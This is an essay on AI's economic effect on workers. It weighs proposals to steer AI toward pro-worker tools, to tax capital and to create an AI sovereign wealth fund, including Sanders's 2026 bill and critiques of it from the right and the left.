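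### Could anyone know which tools to favor?

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans finds a contradiction in the economists' definition. Under that definition, a pro-worker tool must expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Education, for example, spreads skills and so reduces the premium that educated people once earned. Gans says the economists' reasoning would therefore make education's effects on workers mixed, though nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers.

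Both conditions can hold if demand grows faster than supply. If AI doubles the number of people who can diagnose electrical faults while customers want three times as many diagnoses, the skill can become more common and still pay better. But Gans is right that nobody can predict the result from the tool's design, because it depends on how much customers will buy and how many people enter the trade. The economists also say that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society. Their definition misses much of the effect of ride-hailing, for example. Taxi drivers' and chauffeurs' earnings fell from 67 percent of the national average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018, and the economists do not call the technology pro-worker, but they acknowledge that the drivers it brought in vastly outnumber those it hurt.

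Gans also asks which market failure each policy would correct. The answer is clear for the tax proposal and reasonable for antitrust, but "building AI expertise in government" is harder to connect to a particular distortion.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could steer AI toward helping workers. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) points out that cash machines were supposed to eliminate bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis. Planners who favored technologies for their expected effect on jobs might have blocked both. AEI wants government to fund training, protect competition and strengthen the safety net, and it expects higher wages to follow eventually. The delay troubles Cassidy, because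 much of his recent work is about people who died before wages rose.

Acemoglu told Conversations with Tyler that he had never argued for a regulator that would approve or reject tools, and that public policy should play a supporting role while the aspirations of technology companies change. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), he said at the essay's launch that government could not do the job alone, and Autor spoke of steering AI "modestly". They thus answer the charge of central planning, but Acemoglu considers a change of outlook most important, and he and his coauthors admit in the essay that, as economists, they have little to say about how to change a scientific field's ideology.

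The economist Noah Smith doubts that there are many options to choose from. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, written about nine months after *Power and Progress* appeared, he says he could not find one example in the book of a union or government pushing a company toward a different technology to benefit workers. Acemoglu has since offered a partial answer. He told Cowen that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they introduced robots, while American companies did not. This suggests that employers can use similar machines differently, but not that a government made them do so. A better precedent for public action is a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10 percent of American hospitals to nearly all of them within a decade. It shows that government can speed up the adoption of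 a technology it has picked, though picking one that raises the value of workers' skills is harder.

Smith also disputes the history, and his objection bears on Cassidy's account of Engels' pause. He quotes estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that British real wages rose about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose about 16 percent. On those figures, a labor share of 60 percent would have fallen only to about 58. Wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, and the share of profits rose largely at the expense of landlords. Even so, weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Crafts's estimates therefore don't undercut Cassidy's sympathy for displaced workers, but they make the period a weaker precedent for a large shift of income from labor to capital.

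The two sides also cite different evidence on robots. Noahpinion lists studies from Canada, Spain, Japan and elsewhere in which automation was mostly associated with higher employment. Acemoglu replies, in effect, that automation reduces labor's share of what a company or industry produces. Both can be right, because a company that doubles its output with robots can hire more people and still spend a smaller share of its income on wages.

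Smith would rather raise workers' incomes directly, through stronger bargaining institutions and wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. A subsidy would also steer technology somewhat, since it would reward businesses for finding technologies that make people worth hiring. Workers would still get the money even if businesses could not foresee which technologies those were. Taxing labor and software equally has a similar advantage, because tax authorities would not have to judge which tools are pro-worker, as officials who award grants or buy software for schools would. Those officials could easily be wrong.

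## Sharing the gains through taxes and public ownership

Taxing the gains from AI and sharing them out can work even where steering fails. Steering depends on jobs in which a person with a good tool is worth more than the tool alone. Suppose software can do all of a bookkeeper's work for $5,000 a year. Even if the government funds better tools for bookkeepers, few employers will pay someone $50,000 a year to use them. The more jobs AI can do in full, the less steering can achieve, and the more of people's income has to come from taxes or ownership.

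Redistribution depends more on politics than wages do. Employers pay wages because they need the work done, and workers can refuse to do it, whereas a benefit lasts only as long as the legislature keeps voting for it.

### Would a democracy respond?

Cassidy is fairly confident that the political system would intervene if labor's share of income fell as far as it does in his thought experiment, to 40 or 30 percent. He told Klein that the system was "just not going to sit back and take that". The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, whom he cites in the last chapter of his book, thinks capitalism's problems have grown too large to solve and that the system will eventually collapse. Cassidy responds that politics has always rescued capitalism before. The basic income he has in mind is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, an idea he associates with Elon Musk's circle. His model for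 public ownership is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the one Norway built with its oil money. Combined with heavier taxes and regulation, these measures would produce what he calls managed capitalism.

He said three times in that answer that democracy has to survive for this to happen. Even if it does, voters' anger might not lead to new laws. Cassidy told Klein that the bailout after the 2008 financial crisis was "too successful". The worst was over in about six months, the stock market recovered, and by early 2010 Congress had lost interest in major change. The Great Depression, by contrast, lasted a decade. He wondered how big a crisis it would take to produce massive change in a political system as dysfunctional as America's.

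A slow fall in the labor share might never produce one. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe four scenarios for the federal budget in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In the harshest, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office projects, 6 percent of workers lose their place in the economy, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. They estimate that half a point of extra productivity growth would make the economy 16 percent larger after thirty years, so a full point would make it roughly 35 percent larger. If workers would have received half of national income without the extra growth, and their total pay were the same with it, their share would be about 37 percent.

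That is within the range where Cassidy expects the political system to act. But getting there would take thirty years, and total pay could still be rising for most of that time. A sudden loss of office jobs would be harder to ignore, and Cassidy thinks it would dominate politics for ten or fifteen years.

### The double movement

Cassidy expects a backlash, based on Polanyi's idea of the double movement. Polanyi, who fled Austria after the fascists took power, thought that free-market experiments disrupted so many lives that people demanded protection from the market. He based this on nineteenth-century Britain and saw the pattern again between the world wars, when governments restored the gold standard and depression followed.

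In the 1930s the reaction produced both socialism and fascism, and Polanyi concluded that capitalism and democracy could not coexist. The New Deal and Britain's postwar Labour government later persuaded him that a middle ground was possible. Cassidy regards the past forty years as another attempt at an unregulated global market. He sees the reaction in Trump's economic nationalism on the right and in the center-left's arguments over what to offer instead. He expects parts of both sides to unite on an anti-AI ticket, and pointed Klein to Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on the centers that train AI.

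Polanyi's theory gives Cassidy good reason to expect a reaction, but less reason to expect redistribution. Tariffs, a moratorium and a wealth fund would all fit the theory, yet only the fund would distribute income from AI. A moratorium would protect some jobs by preventing the gains. Polanyi's view in the 1930s also raises a problem for Cassidy's condition, because an economic shock severe enough to force a democratic response might destroy the democracy first. Cassidy recognizes this, and told Parramore that the rise of right-wing authoritarianism had made Polanyi's skepticism much more relevant.

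### Wages and the tax base

In 2025, Cassidy outlined a more practical center-left program to Parramore. Full employment comes first. He said wages at the bottom had risen for the first time in decades since the Federal Reserve began aiming for lower unemployment about ten years earlier. Because unions are weak, he would add wage boards, which set minimum pay across an industry, and regional minimum wages tied to the local cost of living. He also wants antitrust enforcement, climate policy, international cooperation against tax evasion, and perhaps a global wealth tax.

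The wage measures suit an economy in which employers still need many workers. A wage board can stop employers from using the threat of AI to hold down pay. But it can do little for workers whose employers no longer need them, and by making labor more expensive it gives employers another reason to automate. Full employment also has a political weakness. Cassidy draws on the Polish economist Michał Kalecki's argument that business owners will not support it for long because it loosens their control of the workplace.

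Cassidy said a global wealth tax could become essential if AI caused another big shift of income from labor to capital, because the shift would further erode the tax base. Such a shift reduces revenue when a government taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. American payroll taxes, for example, apply to earnings from work, while a shareholder generally owes nothing on a rising stock until selling it. Suppose a government collects 30 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income in an economy with a total income of 100. If labor's share is 60 percent, the government collects 24. At 40 percent, it collects 21, while more people need help. The economy would have to grow by 14 percent to restore the lost revenue.

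A wealth tax would apply to gains that owners had not yet cashed in. A global tax would leave them fewer places to move their money, although any country that stayed out could profit by attracting it.

Faster growth would not solve the budget problem by itself. In the mildest scenario that Dynan and colleagues describe, everyone's income rises in proportion, and after thirty years federal debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP than it otherwise would be. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security payments to people already retired rise with prices rather than wages. If Congress decided to share the growth with retirees and other beneficiaries, much of the reduction in debt would disappear.

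### A public stake in AI companies

Public ownership would give the government a claim on profits without waiting for shareholders to sell. Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's stake. Companies with other lines of business would first have to separate them from their AI business.

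Sanders's fund would differ a good deal from the Norwegian fund that Cassidy has in mind. Norway invests its oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world and has built up more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). This turns income from one unreliable industry into a stake in many, whereas Sanders's fund would leave all its money in one industry. His fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), or about $20,600 per American.

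Sanders also wants a seven-member commission to vote the shares and choose company directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. The bill would therefore both redistribute profits and steer companies' decisions, and these aims could conflict. If the commission blocked a product that would replace a million clerks, it would protect their wages but reduce the profits that pay for everyone's dividend.

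That dividend would be modest. Sanders's office says a 5 percent annual payout could give everyone more than $1,000. If the fund yielded 4 percent, it would produce $280 billion a year, or about $820 for each of 340 million people. Payments of that size would leave none of the yield for the health care, education and housing that the bill is also meant to fund. Even 4 percent may be optimistic. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends but acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable. If the companies paid out 1 percent of their market value, each person would get about $206.

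In an American economy of a little over $30 trillion, one percentage point of labor share is worth more than $300 billion a year. The fund's yield of $280 billion a year would offset a fall of less than one point, but Cassidy's thought experiment involves a fall of ten or twenty. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, nearly fifteen times the fund's yield, before taxes recovered some of it from the better-off.

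The fund might grow as labor's share of income fell. If AI pushed that share down to 30 percent and AI companies kept the profits, their stock could be worth far more than $7 trillion. But if competition kept AI cheap, the gains could go to insurers, banks and retailers that had cut their staff, and the fund would own no stock in them. A fund that held stock across the whole market, as Norway's does, would be better insurance for workers.

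Public ownership has unusually broad support for a radical idea. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans favored making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). President Trump has talked about making the public a partner in AI companies, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that large and permanent job losses would probably require long-term income support, which could be funded by higher taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains.

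Sanders's bill has stalled. BillTrack50 (2026) lists a single sponsor and no action since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

### Objections from Sanders's own side

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the left. Baker, in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, thinks AI companies are probably in a massive bubble. He notes that the chipmaker Nvidia was worth roughly 20 percent of US GDP at its peak, while Microsoft never reached 6 percent in the bubble of the late 1990s. Sanders's office answers that the companies will bear the losses if valuations fall. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but households that relied on the dividend would still lose income. Alaska's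 oil-funded dividend fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 a year later.

Baker also fears that the fund would steer more public money to Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. That objection would be fair if the fund bought shares, but it would take them as a tax, and the bill prohibits bailouts.

His worry about political power is harder to dismiss. He asks why any progressive would give Trump more influence over private business, and points out that Americans have elected Trump twice. As safeguards, the bill would let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and would allow no more than four of the seven to belong to one party. Sanders's office also says the president would choose from bipartisan lists. But under the bill, the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House would submit those lists, so a party that controlled both chambers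 would control every list. The Hoover Institution notes that even Norway's fund, widely considered the best-governed in the world, faces political disputes over which companies to exclude and how to use its votes.

Even honest officials would face a conflict of interest, because a government that depends on AI dividends loses money when it regulates AI companies strictly or lets in a cheaper foreign rival. Zuckerman suspects that a fund might end up protecting the companies from regulation and competition.

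Baker proposes that all companies pay their corporate tax in non-voting shares, so a 25 percent tax rate would give the government 25 percent of the shares. The government would receive part of the gains from AI at whichever companies made them, including an insurer or retailer that had cut its staff. This is closer to Cassidy's Norwegian model than Sanders's bill is, though the government would give up the power to steer companies. Baker would also start overtime pay at 32 hours a week instead of 40. If everyone worked the shorter week, the same amount of work would employ 25 percent more people, but their weekly pay would stay the same only if hourly pay also rose by 25 percent.

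The public could also build AI itself. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) points to Apertus, a publicly developed model that is well behind the leading ones on benchmarks but far more transparent. Public models could put pressure on a monopoly, but they would do less for wages, since an employer can replace a worker with a public model as easily as with a private one.

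Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, questions whether AI needs a special remedy. Americans already go from having a job to not having one more than 60 million times a year. Generous unemployment benefits, along with health care, child care and other programs that do not depend on a job, can make those moves relatively painless. Bruenig also expects competition among models to stop a few AI companies from capturing a huge share of national income. If wealth did become too concentrated, governments could use two old tools, targeted corporate taxes and more social ownership.

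Cassidy would probably accept most of this, since his own remedies are mostly old ones. But the number of job losses is a poor guide to how long they last. Many people who lose a job today find another within months and pay taxes on their wages again. If displacement were permanent, governments would spend more on benefits and collect less tax from wages, so they would need to get much more of the money for the old remedies from capital.

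They would also need a political majority. Cassidy told Parramore that the biggest challenge was building a coalition when much of the old working class had moved to the right. Bruenig cites a poll that makes his forecast of a basic income look doubtful, at least for now. Asked how to deal with unemployment caused by AI, 54 percent of Americans chose creating good-paying jobs, and only 17 percent chose direct income support.
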